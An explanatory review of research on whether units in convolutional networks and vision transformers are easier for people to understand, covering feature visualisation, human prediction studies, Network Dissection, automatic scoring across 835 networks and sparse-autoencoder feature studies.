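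A Fourier parametrisation describes the image as a sum of waves, from low frequencies, which form broad shapes, to high frequencies, which form fine detail. The search adjusts the strengths z of the waves instead of the pixels, and a set of weights w boosts the low frequencies:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Fine detail can still appear, but only if the gradient favours it consistently. Some researchers go further and restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce. The results look realistic, but it is then hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the generative model and how much from the network under study.

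Olah and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, popularised a combination of these techniques and demonstrated it on InceptionV1. Later researchers adopted their settings. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that these settings did not carry over well to other networks, and that the best values could differ even between two units in the same layer. For each unit, they therefore chose a separate number of steps and a separate strength for the term that makes pictures of that unit differ from one another. They could not revisit every other choice in the method. A comparison of architectures that uses the standard settings throughout may partly measure how closely each network resembles InceptionV1.

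### Do the pictures help people?

A feature visualisation can be attractive without being very informative about the unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could use these images to predict a unit's behaviour. In two of the three conditions, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that weakly activated it. These images were synthetic in one condition and ImageNet photographs in the other. The third condition had no reference images. In each trial, participants chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate the channel, rated their confidence and learned whether they were right.

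In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Chance was 50%, and people with no references scored close to that. Participants were also more confident with photographs and, on correct answers, about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline that they expected the synthetic images to beat.

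A second experiment with 23 people repeated the comparison and varied how much the participants saw.

| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine strong and nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment: nine strong and nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment: one strong only | about 65% | 73% |

Experts in CNNs did no better than other participants. It made little difference whether the researchers picked channels at random or used ones known for clear visualisations, so the good examples in publications don't seem to be badly unrepresentative. Participants' opinions of the synthetic images varied widely, and some found them exhausting to interpret.

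Because the test images were also photographs, the reference photographs may have had an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations of a unit are mostly meant to predict its behaviour on natural images. The task was also easy by design, because one test photograph activated the channel extremely strongly and the other extremely weakly. Some participants relied on the weakly activating references as well, so part of the score may come from ruling out the wrong answer. Colin and colleagues later measured this shortcut.

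The experiment covers only one network, InceptionV1, so it cannot show whether convolution helps. Feature visualisation had only modest success even on this network, which researchers had tuned the method for. A few photographs explained the network's units better than the visualisations did.

### Choosing the right part of a transformer

Applying the method to a transformer requires deciding what to visualise. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) began with the keys, queries and values, the vectors that attention uses to move information between patches. The images consisted mostly of fine, noisy patterns, and those from early layers looked much like those from late ones. They then got far clearer images from the hidden units of the MLP, the small fully connected network in each block. To visualise each unit, they maximised the sum of its activations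 over all patches.

They attribute the difference to the number of dimensions available. The Base-size ViT represents each patch with 768 numbers almost everywhere, but the MLP expands these to 3,072 before compressing them again. The extra dimensions may let the network keep its features separate. This is plausible, but InceptionV1, a CNN, has only 480 units in its mixed3b layer, and many of them give readable pictures.

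The choice of coordinates may matter more. Features have a reason to line up with the MLP's hidden units, as they do with a CNN's channels, but not with single coordinates of keys or queries, since rotating both in the same way leaves every attention score unchanged. A picture of one coordinate of a key may therefore be meaningless even if the network keeps all its features separate. The MLP should give better pictures under either explanation, and Ghiasi and colleagues did not test the two against each other. One observation supports their explanation. They found roughly meaningful pictures for the 768 numbers that enter the attention layers in early blocks but not in later ones, where the network presumably has more features to store.

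The MLP pictures progress from edges and textures in early layers to parts and whole objects in later ones, much as in CNNs. They also suggest that transformer units learn to respond to local parts of an image. For example, the picture for one unit in the fifth block resembled gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, that unit was active on the gravel patches but not on the lizard. The last block, however, spreads information across all the patches. The final classifier was still right 75.75% of the time on average when applied to a single image patch instead of the classification token, compared with 84.20% normally.

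Some of the pictures led to testable predictions. The researchers noticed that pictures from ViTs had more convincing backgrounds than those from CNNs, so they masked the main object in ImageNet photographs. On a normalised measure of how often the correct label was among the top five guesses, the Base-size ViT scored 31.6% from the background alone, and ResNet-50 scored 18.7%. The rectangular masks sometimes hid part of the background, and the two networks may differ in more than architecture. Still, this is a good use of the method because the conclusion rests on a separate measurement.

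Training also affected what the pictures showed. In a ViT from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, one unit's synthetic picture resembled skulls and tombstones. The photographs that activated it most included bloody weapons and zombies, which suggests that the unit responds to death in general. The synthetic picture alone would probably not have shown how broad the category was. Ghiasi and colleagues found no units for such broad categories in similar ViTs trained only to classify images.

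The researchers applied the method to 38 transformers, including some with stronger built-in spatial structure, such as Swin and ConViT. They presented the results as galleries of pictures without scores, which makes them a less useful test of architectural priors than they could have been.

Their procedure for generating the images adds random noise at each step, a large amount at first and then gradually less. Zimmermann and colleagues object that this effectively makes it a random search for activating images, and report that the pictures become unintelligible with less noise. They therefore left transformers out of the synthetic part of their study. The objection is reasonable, but researchers accept random shifts for CNNs, and those also change what the search maximises. With either noise or shifts, the picture reflects the unit's average response to altered copies of an image, which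 may differ from its response to the image itself.

### Fixing the frequencies

Fel and colleagues propose another explanation for the failures. When they used the standard Fourier method to make pictures for a ViT's output classes, the pictures had much more high-frequency content than photographs do. Older CNNs such as VGG did not have this problem, but the method also failed on ResNet50V2, a newer CNN. Fel and colleagues suspect that boosting the low frequencies stops working in very deep networks. If so, the failures have little to do with convolution, and the important difference is between older and newer networks.

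Their remedy, called MACO, separates each wave's magnitude from its phase. The magnitude r is the strength of the wave, and the phase φ determines where its peaks fall. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over a set of photographs and searches only for the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

The picture therefore cannot build up more high-frequency content than an average photograph has. This also removes the need for a separate penalty and cuts the kinds of random alteration from about ten to two, cropping and added noise.

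The researchers compared the methods on 500 ImageNet classes. FID measures the distance between the synthetic images and real photographs of the same classes, so lower is better. Accuracy in this table is how often other classifiers recognise the class an image should represent, averaged over six classifiers.

| Network | FID, standard Fourier method | FID, MACO | Recognised, standard Fourier method | Recognised, MACO |
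|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2 (CNN) | 318 | 313 | 38% | 91% |
| ViT | 258 | 242 | 40% | 64% |
| FlexiViT (a transformer) | 250 | 231 | 40% | 81% |

Which architecture does better depends on the visualisation method and the measure. With the standard method, six other classifiers recognised the pictures from all three networks about equally often. With MACO, they recognised the CNN's pictures clearly more often, but all six are CNNs and may be better at recognising pictures from another CNN. Both transformers had better FID scores than the CNN with either method.

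Fel and colleagues also analysed answers from 174 participants in a prediction study. Each trial showed two copies of a photograph with a square covering a different part of each, and participants chose the copy they thought would activate an output unit more. Seeing MACO visualisations raised the odds of a correct answer to between 2.0 and 2.5 times those of people who saw no visualisations. The standard method gave no significant improvement. Participants found the ViT the hardest of the three networks to predict, and their odds of answering correctly were about 1.6 times higher for ResNet50 and 1.4 times higher for VGG16.

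The statistical analysis doesn't establish that visualisation works better on CNNs. It treated the gap between networks as the same in every condition, including the one without pictures, and a version that let the gap vary didn't fit the data any better. People may have found it harder to guess how the ViT would respond to a covered photograph, however good its pictures were.

MACO's more realistic images are far from the ones that activate a unit most. When the researchers removed MACO's crops, its noise and the mask that hides unimportant regions, the activation of the FlexiViT output units rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs. Fixing the magnitudes could also hide a real sensitivity to unusual fine detail, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to deviate from the frequencies of natural images.

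More recent studies tend to combine synthetic pictures with photographs or use photographs alone. Colin and colleagues (2026) studied six transformers and showed participants a MACO picture of each feature together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active, so we can't tell from the results how much the synthetic picture contributed. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had people interpret features of ViT, CLIP and DINOv2 from strongly activating photographs, and reports that also showing the most active patch and the image's class helped significantly. It found edges and curves in the early layers, as in CNNs. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) returns to synthetic images and applies a single framework to CNNs and ViTs, including their intermediate layers. Using one framework removes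 an obvious source of bias, but it can still suit one architecture better than another, as InceptionV1's settings did.

### The same architecture after robust training

Adversarially robust training can change feature visualisations even when the architecture stays the same. During this training, an algorithm alters each image slightly to cause as large an error as possible, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. This makes the network less sensitive to tiny changes across many pixels. Fewer noise-like patterns then raise a unit's activation, so gradient ascent more often produces recognisable shapes.

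Zimmermann and colleagues included an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 in their human study of nine networks, which used the same two-image task as Borowski and colleagues. With synthetic references, people did significantly better on the robust version than on the ordinary one. They also did better on it than on any other network in that part of the study except InceptionV1, though photographs were still far more helpful. The two versions have the same architecture, so the gain must come from training. Most comparisons between CNNs and transformers change several things at once, so they are weaker evidence about what makes visualisation work.

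Noisy feature visualisations are harder to interpret because the patterns that raise a unit's activation most efficiently may have little to do with what the network uses in ordinary photographs. Ghiasi and colleagues found that removing fine detail from photographs reduced the accuracy of ResNets much more than that of ViTs, yet gradient ascent on a ViT tends to produce images full of fine detail.

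### Pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how large this gap can become by building networks whose pictures have nothing to do with their normal behaviour. They started with InceptionV1. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers added a detector E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, then connected the units so that

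B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and the new unit A behaves exactly like the feather unit. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A behaves like the doughnut unit. The picture of A therefore shows doughnuts, even though A responds only to feathers in photographs.

The detector was right 99.49% of the time, which is not surprising because synthetic images look so different from photographs. Applying the trick to every unit in the last layer reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The trick could make a unit's visualisation show another unit's picture, or even the Mona Lisa. A second method needs no detector, and instead adds units that are inactive on photographs but switch on at the much higher activations that visualisation produces. This method gave all 512 units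 in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same picture without any loss of accuracy.

Neither convolution nor robust training prevented either trick, although robust training made the second slightly harder because the activations from photographs and synthetic images were closer together. Both tricks are deliberate manipulations, so they show what is possible, not what usually happens in an honestly trained network. They matter most for outside auditors, whom a developer could mislead this way.

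Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. If a synthetic picture of a class explains how the network recognises that class, it should activate many of the same units in the intermediate layers as real photographs of the class do. They compared activations at every layer, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The synthetic pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, so the activations for a synthetic picture of a cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of a cat as the activations for a photograph of a pizza were. Similarity rose only in the last third.

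The check used ten classes and only last-layer units, so pictures of earlier-layer units might do better. But it tested the network on which the method is supposed to work best. So a clear picture from a CNN is not enough to show that the method has captured how the network processes photographs.

### What kind of structure would help?

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualisation is guaranteed to show how a unit behaves. They considered whether someone who knows the images that activate a unit most and least, and the activation for each, can predict its activation on another image.

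Suppose two units depend only on an image's brightness, which ranges from 0 to 1. The first stays at zero until brightness 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1. The second rises steadily to 1 by brightness 0.5 and stays there. Both have their lowest activation on a black image and their highest on a white one, so visualisation can return the same pictures for both. But at brightness 0.5, the first unit is at its minimum and the second is at its maximum. Any prediction made from those pictures for that brightness is therefore wrong by at least half the full range for one of the units, which is no better than always guessing the midpoint.

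The researchers proved results of this kind for several classes of functions.

| What someone knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| It is part of a trained neural network | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine (made of flat or straight-line pieces) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
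| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that reliable visualisation requires knowing more about the network in advance, and suggest building suitable structure into the architecture. This supports architectural priors in general, but not convolution in particular. A typical CNN with ReLU units is piecewise affine, which is one of the classes with no guarantee. It can reproduce the brightness example by applying either function to each pixel and averaging the results. Both versions are local and use the same weights everywhere, so the constraints of convolution don't rule out the problem.

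The theorems describe the worst case, in which predictions must be correct on every possible image, including ones nobody would ever photograph. Trained networks may avoid most of the bad cases. Borowski's participants predicted activations better than chance, which is consistent with the theorems because a person's guesses can suit a particular unit. The theorems rule out a guarantee based on the pictures alone. They don't settle whether ordinary training tends to produce units for which the pictures work, or whether it does so more often in CNNs.

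A low limit on how fast activations can change would help somewhat, and engineers could build one into a network or encourage it through training. Linearity might also help. If a unit computes w · x and the penalty is λ‖x‖², the best image is w/(2λ), a scaled picture of the unit's weights. This picture determines how the unit responds to every other image, up to a scale and a constant. Without such a penalty, the best image only pushes every pixel to its limit, which is why even affine units fail in the table when they have several inputs.

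Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs of this in 84 units of InceptionV1. They measured how much the direction of gradient ascent turned during its first steps from a strongly activating photograph, and compared this with how well people had understood each unit in an earlier study. Units whose direction turned less tended to be easier to understand, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But a second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, barely correlated with people's scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary and suggest training networks to be more linear to see whether people understand them better.

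## Do people find the units of convolutional networks easier to understand than those of transformers?

Synthetic pictures are an unreliable guide to what a unit responds to, so researchers who compare whole networks have mainly used photographs. Some check whether a unit's activity matches objects that people have labelled in the photographs. Others ask people to predict which photographs will activate the unit. The few comparisons that include both CNNs and transformers found small differences, and which kind of network scores higher depends on the scoring method.

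### Matching units to labelled concepts

The earliest large comparison, *Network Dissection* (2017), covered only CNNs. Bau, Zhou and colleagues treated each convolutional unit as a tool for marking out one concept in a photograph. They assembled Broden, a dataset of 1,197 labelled concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels.

For each unit k, the researchers found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the photograph x and kept the region above that level, Mₖ(x). If L_c(x) is the region labelled with concept c, the overlap between unit and concept is

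IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where both sums run over the images. This "intersection over union" is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never touch. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts qualify, only the best match counts.

A threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. But high scores are often impossible, because a unit's region covers only about 0.5% of all positions. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels, even a unit that is active only on that concept can't score much above 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

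The researchers also asked people to judge the labels for an AlexNet (an early CNN) trained to recognise scenes. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels as good descriptions, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method therefore works best in late layers, where the researchers compared networks.

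Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units deserve this attention. Earlier work had suggested that a random mixture of units is as meaningful as any one unit. They took the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, f(x), and multiplied them by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new "unit" was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. This loses no information. If g is the rest of the network, it can undo the rotation and give exactly the same answers:

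g(Qᵀ Q f(x)) = g(f(x))

Rotating the channels reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, also retrained AlexNet's later layers, which reached 51.9% accuracy with the original channels and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The rotation therefore made individual units much harder to interpret but left the channels about as useful to the network.

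This is good evidence that training lines features up with units. The ReLU, which acts on each channel separately, is a more likely cause than convolution. A transformer's MLP also applies its nonlinearity to each hidden unit separately, so those units should be meaningful too.

Zhou and colleagues ranked networks by the number of different concepts detected in the last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet (called InceptionV1 above) and AlexNet. They suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable, but the size of the layer also matters. The last layer has 2,048 units in their ResNet and 512 in their VGG, and dividing the number of concepts by the number of units puts VGG first.

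An experiment with AlexNet supports this. The researchers tripled its last convolutional layer to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers after it with global average pooling. Accuracy changed by about half a percentage point, but the widened layer had detectors for many more concepts. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

Training also changed the number of detectors when the architecture stayed the same. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains many objects. Versions of AlexNet trained without human labels learned many texture detectors but few object detectors. One version trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors.

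Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its internal axes more easily. ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalisation and still lead the ranking, so other differences must outweigh its effect.

### Nine networks and 767 units

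In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues added transformers to the comparison and used people's predictions instead of a list of concepts. They used the two-image task that Borowski and colleagues had developed for GoogLeNet. They tested seven CNNs and two vision transformers, picking 84 units at random from each network, and they report choosing the transformer units only from the MLPs. Thirty people judged each unit. Including some extra units for follow-up tests, they studied 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check.

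With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Few of the differences between networks were statistically significant, and the researchers found none that mattered in practice. When planning the study, they had decided that a gap of ten percentage points would matter.

ConvNeXt and the ViT both scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study. ConvNeXt is a CNN, so the transformer architecture can't explain both low scores, although the result is sometimes taken as a point against transformers. Both networks are newer, larger and more accurate than GoogLeNet, which has 6.8 million parameters compared with ConvNeXt's 89 million.

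The study included two pairs of networks with the same architecture but different training data. One ResNet and one ViT were trained on about a million labelled ImageNet photographs, while their CLIP counterparts were first trained on 400 million captioned images. The extra data did not raise the average score, but it seemed to change which layers had the clear units, and it did so in the same way for the CNN and the transformer. In both CLIP networks, units in later layers were easier to understand than those in earlier layers. This trend was much weaker in the two ImageNet networks.

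The 80% figure comes from the easy version of the task, in which both test photographs are extreme cases. For two ResNets, the researchers repeated the experiment with less extreme test photographs, such as one that still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of the dataset. People's accuracy dropped sharply. The units that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

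People who learn about a unit from its most extreme photographs can recognise other extreme cases but understand its ordinary behaviour much less well. The researchers did not test people on the harder versions of the task with a transformer's units. Two networks with equal scores on the easy task could differ on the harder ones.

### Scoring 835 networks automatically

The experiment on nine networks cost about $12,000, so testing hundreds of networks this way is impractical. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let E⁺ be nine photographs that activate a unit strongly and E⁻ nine that activate it weakly. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test photograph q and the photographs in a set E. Then

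Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

measures how much more q resembles the strongly activating photographs than the weakly activating ones. If q⁺ is the test photograph that activates the unit more and q⁻ is the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ( α [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)] )

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers set the constant α so that the results roughly matched people's scores on 5% of the units from the earlier study. A unit's final score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test photographs.

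The automatic scores closely match the human ones, with a correlation of 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units. The second figure is close to the maximum of about 0.82 possible given the noise in people's answers. To test whether the scores could predict new results, the researchers took GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 and picked the 42 untested units with the highest automatic scores and the 42 with the lowest. The 236 people who then tried the task did best on the first group, worst on the second, and in between on randomly chosen units.

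Zimmermann and colleagues applied this score to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. The best units score about 0.95 in nearly every network, so most of the variation between networks comes from their worst units.

The four networks with the widest spread are all from the ResMLP and GMixer families, which use fully connected layers instead of convolution or attention to move information between patches. Many of their units score only slightly above chance (0.5).

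This could mean that networks with very weak spatial priors form units that are harder to understand. However, the researchers show only one low-scoring unit from each of the four networks, and three of those units are in layers that combine information across positions. A unit in such a layer may describe an arrangement of positions and have no visual pattern of its own. If so, its low score reflects the choice of unit as much as the quality of the representation.

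Networks that classify ImageNet more accurately tend to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5 to −0.6. The table shows some of the networks that no other network beat on both accuracy and score.

| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Average automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | CNN | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | CNN | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | CNN | 81.2% | 0.901 |
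| EVA-02 Small | Transformer | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| ViT-B/8 | Transformer | 85.8% | 0.871 |
| CAFormer-B36 | Convolution and attention | 88.1% | 0.864 |

The ResNet-50 is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet and scores only 0.007 lower. EVA-02, a transformer, is more than 16 points more accurate than GoogLeNet and scores 0.018 lower, which is still in the top fifth of the range of scores. A transformer can therefore be accurate and nearly as readable as GoogLeNet by this measure, but these are the best cases and don't show which type of network scores higher on average.

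Convolution has no advantage in the comparison of layer types either. Linear layers, which contain most of a transformer's weights, scored highest, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. The differences are small but statistically significant. The comparison is observational, since the layers come from different networks and depths.

Wider layers tended to score higher than narrower layers in the same network, as expected if features in narrow layers have to share units. The correlation between width and score was 0.94 when the researchers grouped convolutional and linear layers into five bins by relative width, but only 0.26 across individual layers, so width explains little about any particular layer's score. The widened AlexNet is better evidence that width matters, because the researchers changed its width themselves.

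The score also changes during training, even though the architecture stays the same. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and scored it after each one. Its average score was about 0.93 after the first epoch, higher than any of the 835 fully trained networks, and then declined as accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, then replaces them with more complicated ones that people find harder to recognise.

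### Why GoogLeNet is near the bottom of one ranking and at the top of another

GoogLeNet ranked fourth out of five in Network Dissection and first out of 835 in the automatic comparison. The two methods measure different things, so both results can be correct.

Network Dissection counts the different concepts that a layer's units detect, while the automatic score is an average over units. Suppose one network has 2,000 units in its last layer, 200 of which each detect a different concept, and another has 500 units, 100 of which do. The first network has the higher count, but a randomly chosen unit in the second is twice as likely to detect a concept.

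The methods also examine different parts of the network. Network Dissection ranked networks by their last convolutional layer, where object detectors are most common. The automatic comparison included every layer except the first and last. A network with excellent object detectors in its last convolutional layer but confusing units in its middle layers would rank high in Network Dissection and low in the automatic comparison.

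Network Dissection and the automatic measure also pick out different kinds of units. Network Dissection requires a unit to match a label in Broden, whose labels cover scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A detector for curves of one orientation, like those in GoogLeNet, has no obvious label there. It could still score well on the automatic measure, which only requires that the photographs look alike. A unit that detects chairs of every shape and colour could match the label "chair" even though its photographs look very different.

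Neither ranking is a good test of whether convolution makes units easier to understand, because Network Dissection included no transformers and the 835 networks differ in training data, size and accuracy as well as architecture.

### What people can work out by elimination

The two-image task also lets people rule out the wrong answer, which directly affects the comparison between CNNs and transformers. If the weakly activating examples all show corn and one of the test photographs also shows corn, people can easily choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

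In the control experiment described at the beginning of this reference, Colin and colleagues found that people chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, even without informative examples of what activates a unit.

Subtracting these baselines from the original scores reverses the ranking, with the ViT at 26 points and the ResNet at 23. Colin and colleagues report 27 for the ViT, but the difference between the rounded scores is 26. Subtraction may not be the right correction, however, because a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. The ResNet could have scored at most 40 points above its baseline, and the ViT 46.

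An alternative calculation, which is not in Colin and colleagues' paper, allows for this. Suppose people understand the unit in a share u of the trials and always answer those correctly. In the other trials they rely on elimination and are right with probability b, the baseline. Their overall accuracy a is then

a = u + (1 − u)b, which gives u = (a − b) / (1 − b)

| Network | Original accuracy | Baseline | Points above baseline | Share of the room above baseline |
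|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 | 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 | 0.569 |

By this measure, the two networks are almost equal. Moving each baseline to either end of its 95% confidence interval gives values between about 0.55 and 0.59 for both. The model is crude, since people can partly understand a unit or misunderstand it. Still, neither the ResNet's original lead nor the ViT's lead after subtraction is robust.

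Elimination is arguably not entirely a shortcut, because knowing what a unit ignores is part of understanding it. If so, the original scores should count for more, but they differ by only three points, so the case for the CNN would still be weak.

The automatic score probably has the same problem. Its formula includes the similarity between each test photograph and the weakly activating ones, so a unit can score high because those photographs look alike. Nobody knows how much of GoogLeNet's lead comes from this.

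### Units with several meanings

A unit may score low on any of these tests because it responds to one thing that is hard to recognise, or to several things that are each easy to recognise. Units of the second kind would be less of an obstacle to interpretation if researchers could separate the things they respond to.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures clarity and polysemanticity separately. Clarity is how easily someone can see what a set of example images has in common, and polysemanticity is whether the set contains several distinct meanings. The researchers ran user studies to check these measures against people's judgements.

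In *SPICE* (2026), Lee, Kwon and colleagues study polysemantic units, which have several meanings. Their method groups the concepts that activate a unit into clusters and chooses the number of clusters automatically, whereas earlier methods needed someone to set it in advance. It has no architecture-specific rules, so it works on both CNNs and transformers. Lee and colleagues describe this as the first systematic comparison of polysemanticity across the two, and they also examine how it varies with depth. Compared with asking people to choose between photographs, this is a more direct test of whether transformer units are more mixed than CNN units, though the result will depend on the criterion for treating two clusters as different.

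### Six transformers with much the same design

Colin and colleagues' main study compared SAE features from six vision transformers, using about 13,400 responses from 377 people. It avoided mixed units, and participants could not find the right answer by eliminating a wrong one.

To choose comparable features, the researchers used the same 559 ImageNet photographs for every model and found the three features that mattered most for classifying each photograph. Participants saw examples of a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and then clicked on the feature in a new photograph. A model's localisability is how accurately they clicked. In a second test, participants wrote a short description of the feature.

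Scoring the clicks takes some care, because a feature that is active across most of the image is easy to hit by accident. The researchers ranked all the points in the new photograph by the strength of the feature's heatmap. Let p be the share of points weaker than the one the participant clicked, and m the share weaker than the heatmap's average. For clicks above the average, the score is

s = 50 + 50 · (p − m) / (1 − m)

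If 70% of the points are below average and the participant clicks one that is higher than 85% of all points, the score is 75. A click at the average scores 50, which the researchers treat as chance.

The written descriptions were scored for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, measured with a CLIP model, between a description and the parts of the photographs where the feature is most active. Its chance level is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

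| Model | Training | Localisability | Plausibility | Agreement | Localisability with a different heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 57.8 |
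| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 64.9 |

Localisability varies by 15 points among these similar designs, while the gap between the ResNet and the ViT in the 2023 study was three percentage points. Training may therefore matter at least as much as the choice between convolution and attention, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

ViT-B's lead is fairly secure, because it has the highest agreement and remains first in localisability when the researchers rescore the same clicks with a different heatmap method. The order below it is less certain, because ViT-S falls from second place to fourth under the rescoring. The choice of features may also favour the models trained on labels, since all the features came from an ImageNet classification task, which is closer to how those models were trained than to how the other four were.

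People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 came last in both localisability and agreement. A researcher who looks at a few of its features and finds them clear may be mistaken.

Six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to performance. They based it on finding no significant correlations with standard benchmarks. But the correlation between localisability and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, close to the figure that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 networks with their automatic score. A correlation of that size is not statistically significant in such a small sample, but this is not evidence that the true correlation is zero.

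### Does it help if a feature is local?

A better predictor was locality, the degree to which a feature's activation is confined to a small part of the image. The researchers measured it with a formula known as Hoyer sparsity. For a heatmap x with n pixels,

H(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if every pixel is equally active and 1 if only one is active. In an image of 100 pixels with 25 equally active, it is about 0.56.

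Across the six models, average locality correlated with localisability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). This is probably because a feature that is active only on a dog's ear has heatmaps that point to the ear in every example, while a feature that is active across the whole image leaves the viewer to guess what the images have in common. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) similarly argues that explaining SAE features with their most strongly activating images works when the features are spatially localised but may fail when they are not.

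The heatmaps are another reason, besides the number of models, to treat these correlations with caution. They supply both the measure of locality and the correct answers for the clicks, so errors in them could affect both. Plausibility also depends on the heatmaps, because they determine which parts of the photographs the CLIP model compares with the description. Agreement is the least affected by this problem of the three, since its score uses only people's words, and it has the weakest correlation.

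The researchers tried a second measure, based on how well the heatmaps compress. Heatmaps with activity in a few connected patches compress better than those with scattered activity. This measure correlated significantly with agreement but not with localisability or plausibility.

The 2023 study had found no such link. Zimmermann and colleagues compared people's scores for each unit in its convolutional networks with the local contrast of the unit's activation maps, on the theory that a concentrated response should be easier to spot. The correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. A unit's score also had no meaningful relationship with how rarely the unit was active.

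The two findings are compatible because the earlier analysis compared units within a network, while the later one compared the averages of whole models. Local features may be no clearer than diffuse ones within a model, even if models with more local features are clearer for some other reason. One possible reason is how a model groups objects, since localisability also correlated at 0.84 with how closely a model's broad similarity judgements matched people's. Six models are too few to separate this from locality.

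The tasks differed as well, since people had to know where a unit was active to click on the right place, but not to choose between two whole photographs. The earlier study also used single units, many of which may have had several meanings, so any benefit of locality would have been harder to detect.

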